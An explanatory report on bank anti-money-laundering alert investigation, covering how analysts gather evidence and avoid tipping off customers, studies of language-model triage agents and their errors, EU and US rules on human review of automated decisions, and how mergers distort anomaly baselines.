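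According to its file, the wholesaler sells furniture to domestic shops. A bulk order from a foreign hotel company would be new but plausible, whereas a payment for mobile phones would be harder to explain. The analyst should also check payments from before the period covered by the alert. If the wholesaler furnishes a hotel every second year, payments that look strange in a single week will look normal against five years of records.

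The analyst then looks into the counterparties. The name on a payment does little to identify anyone, so the analyst checks the company register for what the payer does, who owns it and when it was founded. A three-week-old hotel company that shares an address with 200 other companies needs more explaining than one with twelve hotels. The analyst also checks whether the payer appears in the bank's earlier cases and whether the wholesaler has bought from the factory before. A bank mostly sees its own customers' accounts, so it can't see where the hotel company got the €400,000.

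### Looking for evidence on both sides

An analyst who looks only for innocent explanations, or only for red flags, will usually find them. It helps to ask how likely each document would be to exist if the innocent explanation were false. A launderer can write an invoice in ten minutes, so an invoice is weak evidence. The factory's six years of regular deliveries to the wholesaler would be much harder to fake.

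The amounts also matter. The wholesaler kept €20,000 of the €400,000, or 5%. If its accounts show that it normally keeps about 30% of the sale price, the difference is a warning sign, because people who move money for criminals often keep a small commission. But perhaps the €400,000 is a deposit, the factory wanted its money before starting work, and the wholesaler will earn its margin when the hotel pays the balance in June. If so, the contract should include these terms, and a payment in June would support this explanation.

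If the wholesaler instead explains that the new payer has just bought it, the analyst has to confirm the purchase too.

### Asking the customer without tipping them off

Often only the customer has the contract. A bank may ask for it, since questions about a payment are a normal part of knowing a customer. But US law forbids a bank to tell the people involved that it has filed a SAR, or to reveal anything that would show one exists. The EU ban also covers disclosing that the bank is analysing someone for possible laundering.

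The wording of the request therefore matters. "Please send us the contract for the payment you received on 3 March" is an ordinary request. A launderer who reads "Our monitoring system has flagged you for moving money too quickly" learns to slow down, and sending that message may break the law. The employee who normally deals with the company can make the request, and may not need to know about the alert. Asking is also safer early on, because once the bank has decided to report, another question gains little and may warn the customer.

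Customers can't get around the ban by requesting their data. The Dutch Banking Association quotes a recital to the new EU anti-money-laundering regulation that allows for limits on a customer's right to see information about a report. The customer can still ask the data-protection authority to check whether the bank handled the data lawfully. The association also cites a Dutch case in which the online bank bunq's anti-money-laundering duties outweighed a person's request for a detailed explanation of its model.

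Deadlines limit how long an analyst can wait for a reply. A US bank has 30 calendar days to file a SAR after it first detects facts that may justify one, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect. According to the FFIEC manual, the period does not start merely because software has flagged a transaction, but the bank should review the alert promptly. Once the bank has grounds for suspicion, an unanswered email does not extend the deadline. Sanctions allow even less time. Huyut notes that international standards require banks to apply them without delay.

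### Closing, monitoring, escalating or reporting

By this point the analyst can usually close the alert or escalate it. If the bank files a SAR, it also has to decide whether to restrict the account or drop the customer.

Monitoring is the option in between. OCBC's analysts told Zhang and colleagues that some alerts show worrying behaviour before much money has moved. The analysts suggested watching these accounts for a few weeks, because bad activity often appears within that time. Monitoring can become a way to avoid deciding, so for the wholesaler, the analyst should write down a date in June and what should have happened by then.

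Someone new to the case has to be able to follow the decision from the record a year later. "Activity in line with business profile" would fit almost any customer, so nobody can check it. A useful record would show that the payer runs twelve hotels according to the register, that the contract describes a 50% deposit, that the factory has supplied the wholesaler for six years, and that the analyst has not seen a delivery document. That last detail belongs in the record because the next analyst may be able to get the document. The record would also include who made the decision and when.

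### How language models gather evidence and draft narratives

Much of this work is looking things up and writing them down, and banks and vendors now use language models for both. An investigation agent is a language model with access to tools such as a transaction search. *AMLBench* (2026) describes an agent that traces funds on a blockchain. The model receives the case and chooses a query. The software runs the query and adds the result to the history, which the model uses to choose the next query. This repeats until the model submits an answer.

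Developers try to make such agents rely on the evidence. The assistant in *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) has instructions to take facts only from a customer database, cite what it finds there and point out missing information. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) uses several agents to draft SARs, including one that identifies the type of crime and one that searches outside sources, and another model checks the draft. The alert-triage agent in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) may read files, draft a narrative and recommend an outcome, but it may not close a case, file a report or contact the customer.

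OCBC uses a language model for a narrower job, which is to turn the ten features with the largest Shapley values, positive or negative, into a short list of red flags. Analysts first received charts of the values but found them slow to interpret. They preferred the narratives, which they said "provide clear guidance into why an alert is classified as higher risk". They also said they could judge more quickly whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation, and that the text drew their attention to non-financial warning signs they did not usually monitor. This is encouraging, but it comes from feedback sessions with a small team, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how long reviews took before and after the change.

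They also had independent evaluators score three language models from 1 to 5 on 20 alerts. The model they chose got 4.2 for factual accuracy and 2.9 for completeness. The most common errors across all three were overstating Shapley values, sometimes by a factor of ten, and misreading the ratio between money coming in and money going out.

One of the published narratives describes an "entity" that has existed for over 32 years and suggests that this points to "an attempt to use established accounts for illicit purposes". One of OCBC's features is the number of days since the customer's birth, so the entity may well be a 32-year-old person. Analysts had other reasons for confirming this customer as a mule, but the sentence would have sounded just as plausible about an innocent one.

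The instructions make this more likely because they call for suspicious patterns that explain the score, but not for an innocent explanation. All 20 test alerts also involved confirmed mules, so the test could not show what the models write about an innocent customer.

### Making a model cite its evidence

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, built a system in which a language model recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating each alert. A search tool first collects a small bundle of evidence: the reason for the alert, the transactions, the customer's details, the bank's guidance on laundering methods and notes on similar past cases. Each item has an identifier, and the model must cite items from the bundle for every factual claim. It lists supporting evidence separately from contradicting or missing evidence, and suggests what to check next. A second program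 looks for citations to items that don't exist and for amounts or dates that don't match. If it finds any, the model has to try again.

A citation can be correct even if the cited fact didn't drive the recommendation, so the system runs counterfactual checks, which change a fact and compare the results. For example, if the draft recommends escalating the wholesaler because the money left so quickly, the system deletes the €380,000 payment and runs the model again. If the recommendation and the reasoning stay the same, the speed of the payment was not the real reason. A separate set of rules or a scoring model judges whether the change should have mattered. Another version of the check removes a document and tests whether the draft stops relying on it.

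Torres and colleagues compared the full system with simpler ones. Precision and recall here refer to the decision to escalate an alert.

| System | Precision | Recall | Wrong amounts or dates | Invented policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 18% | 78% | – | – |
| Decision trees on alert features | 42% | 66% | – | – |
| Model of the payment network | 46% | 71% | – | – |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 11% | 14% |
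| With evidence search | 49% | 73% | 6% | 5% |
| With search and counterfactual checks | 53% | 75% | 3% | 2% |

The language model alone did worse than ordinary decision trees. Most of the improvement came from giving it the evidence, and the counterfactual checks added a few points. The model working alone invented policy more often, but it had no policy documents to read, so the comparison somewhat overstates the search tool's benefit.

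Even in the best version, 12% of the sentences in the explanations mentioned names or figures that did not appear in the evidence they cited. When the researchers removed a key piece of evidence, the explanation failed to adjust properly about a quarter of the time. An analyst who receives such a draft therefore still has to check it against the sources.

It is unclear how far the results would carry over to a bank. The alerts were synthetic, and the researchers wrote the guidance documents and generated the case notes themselves. The paper doesn't name the language models or specify which of its datasets the scores come from. Torres and colleagues recommend that a bank next test such a system on its own past alerts, and then use it only with human approval. They would also reserve the full procedure for the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts, since every check requires running the model again.

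### Missing documents and convincing mistakes

Citations help only when the evidence is in the bank's records. If the contract that explains a transaction is in the wholesaler's filing cabinet, an agent won't find it, however well it searches. In a good draft, the agent would note that the contract is not in the records, without treating its absence as suspicious or assuming that it exists.

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026), a University of Amsterdam study, tested what an agent adds when it has little new information to find. A conventional model scored simulated mobile-money payments, and the agent investigated those with middling scores. It could look up the payment, the model's score and Shapley values, the accounts' connections and similar past cases. On a sample with equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments, the agent was right 65.0% of the time, compared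 with 71.7% for applying a threshold to the conventional model's score.

In most of their disagreements, the model was right and the agent was wrong, but the agent gave a coherent explanation for its mistake each time. A reviewer who judged the drafts by how well they read would not have been alerted to these mistakes. Karataev (2026), an anti-money-laundering analyst at Citi, similarly argues in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* that success now depends less on getting information faster than on recognising when not to trust a machine's output.

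Newer and stronger models have the same trouble with judgment. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports on a benchmark that Bretton AI released in December 2026, with 79 first-level investigations and 14 leading models. To pass, a model had to make the right escalation decision and produce an accurate record that the bank could defend. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43% of the time. Across all models, 65% of attempts matched the human analysts' decision, but more than half of those fell short of the standard for reasoning and documentation, so only 28% of attempts passed.

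For 11 of the 14 models, errors of judgment caused at least 70% of the wrong decisions. The models had often found the warning signs but drawn the wrong conclusion. Eight models missed necessary escalations more often than they escalated harmless activity, and missed escalations are the more dangerous error in a first-level review. The average pass rate fell to 13% for complex cases with ten or more counterparties, and many companies would deal with more than ten in a week. Bretton sells AI services to banks and has an interest in how people see the problem. The benchmark also compares models with analysts, who can be wrong.

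*ReguSim* (2026) identifies one way a model can draw a wrong conclusion from real warning signs. In simulated stock trading, language models asked to judge a single marked trade tended to call it manipulative when the trades around it were, even if the marked trade was innocent. A bank would make the same mistake if it reported the wholesaler because the factory also supplies a company under investigation. The analyst has to check what the evidence shows about this customer's own payments.

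Huyut, who works at the Turkish bank Kuveyt Türk, found more basic failures in the sanctions experiment. Three language models that a bank could run on its own computers reviewed alerts on synthetic customers. They sent 0.6 to 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 to the second level, compared with 24.4 for a fixed rule that cleared people only when their dates of birth conflicted with the list. The models also seemed about as safe as the rule until Huyut discovered that 21 of the test customers had the wrong dates of birth. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody on the sanctions lists, while the models missed 1.6% to 2.2%.

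One model treated small differences in dates of birth as proof of a different person, and another did the same with typing errors and changes in word order. The third sometimes cleared a customer after writing an explanation that called for escalation. Huyut concludes that such models could reduce a bank's first-level work, but only if a fixed check of the dates comes first and every doubt about a name goes to the second level.

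## Which decisions need a person

Software could in principle make five decisions without a person: raising an alert, closing it, holding a payment, filing a report, and freezing or ending an account. From July 2027, EU rules require a person to take part when a bank drops a customer, but do not expressly require one when it closes an alert. US regulators leave more of the choice to the bank and hold it responsible for the results. Where a person is most useful depends on how many decisions there are, whom a mistake harms, and whether the bank can undo it.

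| Decision | Who suffers from a mistake | Can the bank undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Raising an alert | An analyst, who loses half an hour | Yes |
| Closing an alert | Victims of the crime it missed | It can reopen the alert, but the money may be gone |
| Holding a payment | The customer and whoever is waiting for the money | It can release the payment, but not restore a missed deadline |
| Filing a report | The person reported, who may never know | Hardly, since the report stays on file |
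| Freezing or ending an account | The customer | It can reopen the account, but not repair the damage in between |

The bank with 10,790 alerts a month would file about 430 reports if it filed four for every hundred alerts, as the large US banks did in 2017. It is easy to have a person read each of those reports, but reading every alert takes 45 analysts.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation (Regulation 2024/1624) applies to banks from 10 July 2027. Article 76 lets banks use automated processes, including AI, to make decisions under certain conditions. The system may use only data obtained through customer due diligence, which means the bank's checks on who its customers are and how they use their accounts. Customers may ask for an explanation of a decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious activity report. Some decisions also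 require "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision".

Article 76 requires a person for decisions to take on, refuse, keep or drop a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction (one for somebody with no continuing relationship with the bank), and to increase or reduce the checks on a customer. It does not list raising alerts, closing them or filing reports. Oddly, under this wording a model could close an alert about the furniture wholesaler by itself, but it would need a person to put the wholesaler under closer checks.

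Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* explains that the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already prohibits in principle decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions include decisions that a law authorises, and the Dutch Banking Association considers that the new regulation provides a ground for automated decisions.

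Raising or closing an alert rarely affects a person enough to come under Article 22. But in late 2023 the EU's highest court held, in a case about a credit agency's scores, that a score can itself be an automated decision if people rely on it too heavily (*Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*). So a bank probably cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends.

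The GDPR protects people, not companies, so the furniture wholesaler could not rely on it. How far Article 76 protects companies is less certain, because it refers to "a customer", which would normally include a company, but belongs to a chapter on data protection.

The EU's AI Act adds little here. It sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, but these do not currently include anti-money-laundering systems, according to the Dutch Banking Association. The Act does class the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The association says banks are adopting many of the Act's requirements anyway, such as human oversight, partly because the GDPR calls for similar safeguards.

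Stricter conditions apply when banks pool information to find criminals who use more than one bank. Under the European Union's regulation, a bank may share what a model has generated only if the process had adequate human oversight. A bank that receives such information must assess it before acting against a customer. Without that step, one bank's false positive could lead several others to close a company's accounts.

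### Holding a payment

A fraud system that has seconds to act must place the hold itself, so the bank has to decide how soon a person reviews that hold.

Under the European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation, a bank that knows or suspects that a payment is linked to crime must not carry it out until it has reported the suspicion and followed any instructions from the financial intelligence unit. If the unit does not instruct otherwise within three working days of the report, the bank may release the money after assessing the risks. If the bank had stopped the wholesaler's €380,000 on the Thursday and reported it that day, it would normally have had to wait until the following Tuesday. If the bank cannot hold a payment, or if holding it would probably frustrate the pursuit of the people behind it, the bank may let it through and inform the unit immediately.

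The Dutch Banking Association counts blocking a transaction among the decisions that require meaningful human intervention. The text of Article 76 is narrower and mentions only occasional transactions, whereas the wholesaler has an account. Banks would still be wise to follow the broader reading, because a hold does more damage the longer it lasts. Software can place the hold, and an analyst can decide within hours whether to keep it.

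The customer can often help settle the matter. *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarises a joint statement by US regulators of 2 September 2026 on what banks may tell customers. A bank may say that a delay, restriction or account closure could relate to suspected fraud, and may ask where the money came from or what a payment is for. Banks still may not reveal a suspicious activity report (SAR), but the statement should reassure those that have been too nervous to ask.

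### Filing a report

The European Union's regulation requires the bank's compliance officer to send reports to the financial intelligence unit. In theory, the officer could send a batch that a model had selected and written, so the regulation does not quite require a person to decide on each report. Dutch analysts make that decision today. The Dutch Banking Association says human oversight would matter even more if models filed reports directly, because of the possible effect on individuals.

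There is a strong case for having a person check reports before the bank sends them. A customer cannot challenge a report or even learn of it, so nobody outside the bank is likely to correct a mistake. The bank has little to lose from a mistake, because the regulation protects it from liability for reports it makes in good faith. A careful reader can catch errors in the draft, and with about 430 reports a month, that reader would cost little.

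In the United States, the duty to report also falls on the bank, whatever software it uses.

### Freezing or ending an account

Article 76 clearly requires meaningful human intervention in a decision to drop a customer. Its list does not include freezing an account, although a freeze that stops a company from paying its staff may be as serious for the company as being dropped. A long freeze on an individual's account could also be significant enough to come under the GDPR.

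Regulators can impose large penalties on companies that leave people out of these decisions. The compliance-software vendor Meelo reports in *Automated decisions in KYC* (2026) that the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically, without real human intervention. Losing a bank account would affect most people at least as much as losing access to a driving app. US regulators have already penalised Bank of America and Wells Fargo over faulty filters that automatically froze customers' accounts.

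Volume is a weak reason to automate the decision to drop a customer, because a bank drops far fewer customers than it flags. When stolen money is about to leave an account, software may have to block the account before a person can look at the case. A person should then review the block promptly, and before the bank makes it permanent.

### What US and Hong Kong supervisors expect

FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes in April 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), regulators would generally reserve serious action for significant or systemic failures. A bank that experiments responsibly would face no extra risk of enforcement "solely based on the use of innovative technologies". When deciding whether to act against a bank, FinCEN's director would also consider whether it uses tools such as AI in ways that show its programme is effective. Banks would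 still need independent testing and a compliance officer, who would have to be based in the United States.

This encourages automation, but it does not protect a bank whose model fails badly. Pillsbury stresses that the proposal is not a safe harbour from criminal law and that banks could still be liable for wilful or systemic violations.

The rules are also still a proposal. The comment period closed on 9 June, and the accounting and advisory firm BDO says FinCEN has not announced a target date for the final version. Banks would then have about 12 months to comply. The Federal Reserve did not join the other bank regulators in April, but it proposed matching requirements in July. Morrison Foerster still described these as proposals in late October.

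The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced the 2011 letter SR 11-7 on 17 April, though many descriptions of US practice still cite the letter. The new guidance also replaced a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering work. It is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. The regulators ask these banks to test a model before first use, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and monitor it afterwards, with more rigour for models that matter more.

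Regulators will not criticize a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance covers a conventional triage model but not simple fixed rules. It also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so a bank that uses a language model to investigate alerts has to work out suitable controls itself.

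The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, is pressing them to use more AI. Its *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) lists alert triage among the uses banks have adopted or plan to adopt by 2027. Boards and senior management remain responsible, and must be able to explain how a model works, how the bank validates its results, and how it manages bias, drift (a loss of accuracy as data change) and over-reliance on the system. The HKMA also wants boards to approve a statement of how much AI risk they will accept. That statement would be a natural place to record how many suspicious alerts a bank is prepared to close without a person reading them.

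### The dispute over automatic closure

The Dutch Banking Association accepts that banks may automatically close alerts whose probability of leading to a suspicious activity report (SAR) is below a set threshold. Staff from the operating teams and from the separate risk and compliance function check a random sample of closed alerts. The association calls the justification statistical. Few such alerts would lead to a report, so the bank closes them without finding out what each payment was for.

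Others hold that a person must clear every alert so that the bank can defend the decision later. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, for example, the triage agent may not close a case. The European Union's regulation gives this view some support. It requires banks to assess customers' activity against any relevant information they hold and to keep a record of what they considered and concluded, even if they file no report, until five years after the customer relationship ends.

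A triage model uses only the inputs it is given, which may not include notes in the customer file. Suppose a branch manager visited a wholesaler's warehouse, found it empty and wrote a note in the file. An analyst reviewing an alert on the wholesaler would probably see the note, but the model might close the alert without using it. The bank would then have to explain why it ignored information in its own records.

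But the duty to assess activity also covers activity that raised no alert. In the earlier example, no person looks at the 989,210 customer-months that the system never flagged. If software may decide that most activity needs no human attention, it is hard to see why it should never be allowed to decide the same about flagged activity after a second look. The best answer is that an alert makes a failure look worse afterwards, because a prosecutor can point out that the bank's own system flagged the launderer and that the bank closed the alert without anyone reading it.

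A human decision is not always easier to defend than an automatic one, since the analyst's note may be too vague to check. A good automatic record would include the score, the cut-off, the model version, the features that most affected the score and the results of recent checks on similar alerts. With that record, the bank can explain why it closes alerts of this kind, but it can't show that a particular payment was innocent.

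The volume of alerts is a strong reason not to require a person to review every one. A bank with 20 analysts and 10,790 alerts a month has about 13 minutes for each alert, but a proper review takes 30. If the triage model in the earlier example closes 8,072 of them, the analysts have about 53 minutes for each of the rest. The bank could instead hire 25 more analysts, and those who insist on human review should be asking it to, because without the extra staff, analysts would mostly sign off on alerts they haven't properly reviewed.

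If an analyst costs €60 an hour, the 50 hours needed to find one suspicious alert among those the model closed automatically would cost €3,000. That seems cheap for catching a serious launderer, so a bank cannot defend automatic closure by claiming that the missed cases were not worth the cost of finding.

The average also doesn't show the risk in the alerts just below the cut-off, which are the closed alerts most likely to be suspicious. If the bank closes everything under 5%, staff reviewing the alerts nearest that line would find a suspicious one about every ten hours, at a cost of €600. With a cut-off of 0.2%, finding one would take about 250 hours and cost €15,000. A bank might say it closes obvious false positives in either case, but the description fits well only with the lower cut-off. The cut-off should also be lower for crimes that do more harm, such as financing terrorism.

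Wrongly closing a fraud alert is much harder to repair than wrongly closing a laundering alert, because it can release a payment that the bank still controls, and victims often recover only part of their losses. A bank can reopen a laundering alert and file a late report, perhaps after the same customer triggers another alert. The money may be gone by then, but it had often gone before the first alert.

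Automatic closure therefore seems reasonable for laundering alerts that come from rules, if the cut-off is low and people regularly check what the model has closed. It should not extend to alerts that began with an employee's suspicion or a police inquiry. Those alerts contain information the model is unlikely to have, and they are few enough for analysts to read.

### What makes human intervention meaningful

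Article 76 does not define meaningful human intervention. The best available guide is the test EU data-protection regulators use to decide whether a decision is "solely" automated. According to *Automated Decision-Making and Profiling*, an online guide to the GDPR, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and access to all the relevant data, and must actually review the output before the decision takes effect. Routinely following the recommendation does not count. The law firm Hogan Lovells similarly describes the standard as meaningful and active participation.

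Reviewers can have authority on paper without really deciding anything. This happens if a model recommends dropping the wholesaler, and the analyst can only confirm this or pass the case to a manager who always confirms it. The Dutch Banking Association says that people in oversight roles need a mandate, training, and controls that the system cannot override.

The reviewer also needs information that the model did not have. A reviewer who sees only the score and its main features has no basis for disagreeing with the model, however senior they are. They need the customer file and, before the bank closes an account, usually the customer's explanation. A language model's summary is a poor substitute if the model was told to give only reasons for suspicion.

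Banks can remove time more easily than any other condition without changing a policy. The analyst with 13 minutes may be competent and have access to every document, but will not read a 40-page contract. A bank that relies on human review to satisfy Article 76 should be able to show how long its reviewers spend on each decision and what they opened before making it.

Analysts also need a practical way to overturn a decision. If agreeing takes one click but disagreeing takes a two-page justification and a manager's signature, most analysts will learn to agree. Asking for a short reason in both cases would be better. Managers should not count a reversal as the analyst's error until someone has checked whether the analyst or the model was right.

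Even a well-equipped reviewer can correct only one decision at a time. If an analyst reopens a wrongly closed alert, the cut-off stays the same and the model will close the next alert like it. Someone therefore needs the power to change the model. The Federal Reserve calls this "effective challenge" and asks for people with enough expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

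## Why mergers and restructurings look like fraud

A criminal who takes over a company's account, or launders money through it, causes many of the same changes as a merger. Monitoring software usually has no information about why the changes happened.

### What the bank sees at each step of a deal

Suppose a British packaging company borrows £6.4 million to buy a smaller competitor. The loan arrives one morning, and by the afternoon the company has sent it to a solicitor's escrow account, which holds the money until both sides have done what they promised. A week later the competitor transfers its spare cash, £0.9 million, to the buyer and closes its account. New directors take over the banking, and customers receive letters asking them to pay into a different account.

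The table compares the steps of a typical deal with the examples of potentially suspicious activity in *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing "Red Flags"*, an appendix to the FFIEC's manual for US bank examiners.

| Step | What the bank sees | Nearest US red flag |
|---|---|---|
| The company borrows to pay the seller | A large loan comes in and leaves the same day | A loan paid on behalf of a third party with no reasonable explanation |
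| A new holding company buys the shares | A new account handles large sums, then goes quiet | Large deposits and withdrawals soon after opening, then closure or dormancy |
| The group pools its cash | Transfers between companies with the same directors | Unusual transfers among related accounts |
| The group starts using an old account again | A quiet account becomes busy | Sudden large activity in an account that had little |
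| The buyer pays the competitor's bills | New payees, and invoices in another company's name | Payment from an account that does not belong to the purchaser |
| The business changes its legal form | A similar name with a new tax number | Different tax numbers with variations of one name |
| The competitor has a factory abroad | First payments to a new country | Transfers to a higher-risk place without an apparent business reason |

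Many of these flags have two parts, and software can usually test only one. It can detect a transfer between related accounts or a payment to a new country, but not whether the transfer is unusual for a group that merged last week or whether the payment has a business reason. FFIEC warns that a red flag is not by itself evidence of a crime, and that closer scrutiny should establish whether the activity has a reasonable business purpose. But the list doesn't mention mergers, so an analyst who works through it will find many matches and no reminder that a merger could explain them all.

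Real deals can look stranger than the packaging company's. Gannons Solicitors, a law firm, describes how two managers of a coffee wholesale group bought its parent company from the founder. The managers created a new holding company to buy the shares, the parent company took out a loan, and new shareholders invested at the same time. A bank would probably have seen a company with no history collect money from several people and a business that had just borrowed heavily, then pay most of it to one person.

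### How banks respond to the individual signals

Some of these signals are enough on their own for a bank to stop a company's payments. Evidence comes from the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints from consumers and smaller businesses against British financial firms and publishes its decisions without naming the customer. None of the decisions below describes a merger, but each depends on something that also happens in mergers.

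In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6225111*, a business moved a seven-figure sum from its own account at another bank to Virgin Money, then tried to send it to an investment company. Virgin Money restricted the account from 3 to 19 December 2025 before deciding the payment was safe. The ombudsman considered the restriction proportionate to the amount. A buyer who lost access to the purchase money for 16 days could easily miss the completion date.

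An account that holds money for a single purchase can also confuse a bank. Santander suspected that a company saving to buy property was running a financial business without a licence, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4796178*. The company did not answer the bank's letter, so Santander blocked the account on 24 November 2022. A director phoned on 5 December to explain. Santander received no further information after the call but kept the block until 4 January, about a month longer than the ombudsman thought fair.

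The delay may start at a bank that neither the sender nor the recipient deals with. On Friday 3 November 2023, a law firm sent about £197,000 for a property purchase due to complete that day. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5438582*, a correspondent bank handling the payment for the recipient's bank held it and sent questions to NatWest, the law firm's bank. NatWest's payments team didn't work weekends, and the money arrived the following Wednesday.

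Fraud systems focus mostly on new payees. A careful finance department might send a new supplier a small test payment before the full amount, but a thief testing a stolen account might do the same. In the case described in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6050404*, Virgin Money let a £500 payment through and then stopped £5,000 to the same recipient, partly because a larger payment had immediately followed a small one. Six days later it stopped £10,000 to a new payee. The customer complained that he had already told the bank to expect more payments. The bank replied that its checks are automated and that it cannot bypass them. A company's warning to its bank about a merger may therefore never reach the system that holds the payments.

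Banks also ask questions when a company's ownership changes. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5973407* records that RBS blocked a company's accounts in April 2025, and again in June, while waiting for documents about who owned it. The directors were travelling, and RBS had wrongly told them that they had more time. The closest example involving payments to new countries is that of a personal customer of NatWest International, who complained to the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman. After one large payment abroad for a property, he received notice that the bank would close his account.

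Suspicion about one company can also lead a bank to block a related company's account. Barclays blocked one company's account while it reviewed another account connected to the same directors. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5014094* calls this common industry practice, and it makes sense because criminals often control several companies. But after a merger, an alert about the newly acquired business could stop payments across the whole group.

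### Five warning signs with one cause

An analyst who sees five red flags at once will probably feel more certain than the evidence justifies. Suppose the bank checks for a large loan passing through, new signatories, new payees, transfers between related companies and payments to a new country. Each red flag appears in 50% of suspicious company-months and 5% of legitimate ones, so each multiplies the odds of suspicious activity by ten. If the red flags are independent, all five multiply the odds by 100,000. If one company-month in 1,000 is suspicious, the chance that the activity is suspicious would rise to 99%.

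A merger causes all five signs, so they are not independent. Suppose one legitimate company-month in 2,000 contains a deal and shows all five. Out of 1,000,000 company-months, about 500 legitimate ones would show all five signs, as would about 31 of the 1,000 suspicious ones (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 is about 3%). A company-month with all five signs therefore has about a 6% chance of being suspicious.

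That is still some 60 times the base rate, so the bank should look into it. The figure could be much higher, since a gang that takes over a company also tends to cause several signs at once. If half of the suspicious company-months showed all five signs, the chance would be about 50%. The bank therefore can't tell from the number of red flags alone whether the activity is fraud.

A supervised model would need examples of deals to learn to distinguish them from fraud. At the rate assumed here, a bank with 2,000 business customers would collect about a dozen deal months a year, and analysts would have to label them correctly.

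### One deal causes false alarms and then hides fraud

Before the deal, the packaging company's monthly receipts averaged £400,000, with a standard deviation of £60,000. In the deal month they reach £7.7 million, made up of £0.4 million from ordinary sales, the £6.4 million loan and the competitor's £0.9 million. The z-score is

(7,700,000 − 400,000) / 60,000 ≈ 122.

The alert is reasonable, and a bank would have to justify ignoring a score of 122. The harder problem starts the following month, when the enlarged company receives £750,000 from ordinary sales. The outcome then depends on whether the bank has added the deal month to the baseline.

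If the bank leaves every month that raises an alert out of the baseline, the £750,000 scores 5.8, and later months like it will too until somebody resets the baseline. These repeated alerts can harm the customer. In ACAMS Today, Ivie writes that one mistaken SAR leads to frequent reviews of the customer, and that the bank may end the relationship if the same pattern appears again. For the packaging company, the pattern would appear every month because the company is now bigger.

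The bank could leave out only the deal month and include the later ones. The first £750,000 month would then raise the standard deviation to about £113,000, and the second would score 2.9, just under a threshold of 3.

If the bank adds the deal month to a 12-month window with 11 ordinary months, the mean rises to about £1.0 million and the standard deviation to about £2.0 million. The false alarms stop, because £750,000 is now slightly below average. But suppose a criminal gets into the account and passes £2.65 million of stolen money through it, which brings the month's receipts to £3.4 million. Against the old baseline that month would have scored 50. Now it scores

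(3.4 − 1.0) / 2.0 ≈ 1.2,

and the system raises no alert. Before the deal, any month above £580,000 would have crossed the threshold of 3. Now receipts have to pass about £7.1 million, and the limit stays near that level until the deal month leaves the window a year later.

One month can distort the standard deviation this much because the calculation squares each month's distance from the mean. The deal month accounts for about 92% of the variance in the window.

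If the bank included the month it was scoring in the baseline, some of the damage would occur even in the deal month. In a 12-month window, no month could then score above about 3.3 (the square root of 11), however large it was. The deal month would score 3.3 instead of 122, and a bank with a threshold of 3.5 would never flag a single large month.

Gaps in fraud checks are also riskier in the year after a deal. Staff don't yet know their new colleagues, and suppliers really are changing their bank details, so a forged request attracts less attention than usual. In *Merger Scams and What to Know*, the US bank Synovus warns customers that scammers take advantage of departures from the norm, such as a merger.

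### What a median-based baseline fixes

A bank can build the baseline from medians, which one extreme month barely affects. The median is the middle value when the months are in order of size. To measure the usual variation, the bank takes each month's distance from the median, ignoring the sign, and finds the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD. The score is

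(*x* − median) / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant makes the result comparable with an ordinary z-score when the data follow a bell curve.

Suppose the 11 ordinary months, in thousands of pounds, were 300, 325, 345, 365, 385, 400, 415, 435, 455, 475 and 500. They average 400 with a standard deviation of 60, as before, and have a median of 400 and a MAD of 55. Adding the deal month's 7,700 moves the median to 407.5 and leaves the MAD at 55.

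| Baseline | Score for £750,000 | Score for £3.4m | Receipts needed for an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, without the deal month | 5.8 | 50 | £580,000 |
| Mean, with the deal month | −0.1 | 1.2 | £7.1m |
| Median, with the deal month | 4.2 | 37 | £650,000 |

The median baseline would catch the £3.4 million month easily, and nobody has to remember to remove the deal month. The first three or four £750,000 months would still trigger false alarms, until enough of them had entered the window to change what counts as normal. A launderer who kept up a new pattern for long enough would also stop triggering alerts. The formula fails for a company that receives the same amount in most months, because its MAD is zero, so the bank has to set a minimum MAD.

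To stop the false alarms safely, the bank has to start a new baseline once it has confirmed the merger. If the competitor was also its customer, the bank can add the two companies' histories month by month, leaving out payments between them. Suppose the competitor's receipts averaged £350,000 with a standard deviation of £50,000 and varied independently of the buyer's. The combined average is £750,000, and the standard deviation is √(60,000² + 50,000²), or about £78,000. The first ordinary month after the deal then scores zero, while the £3.4 million month scores 34.

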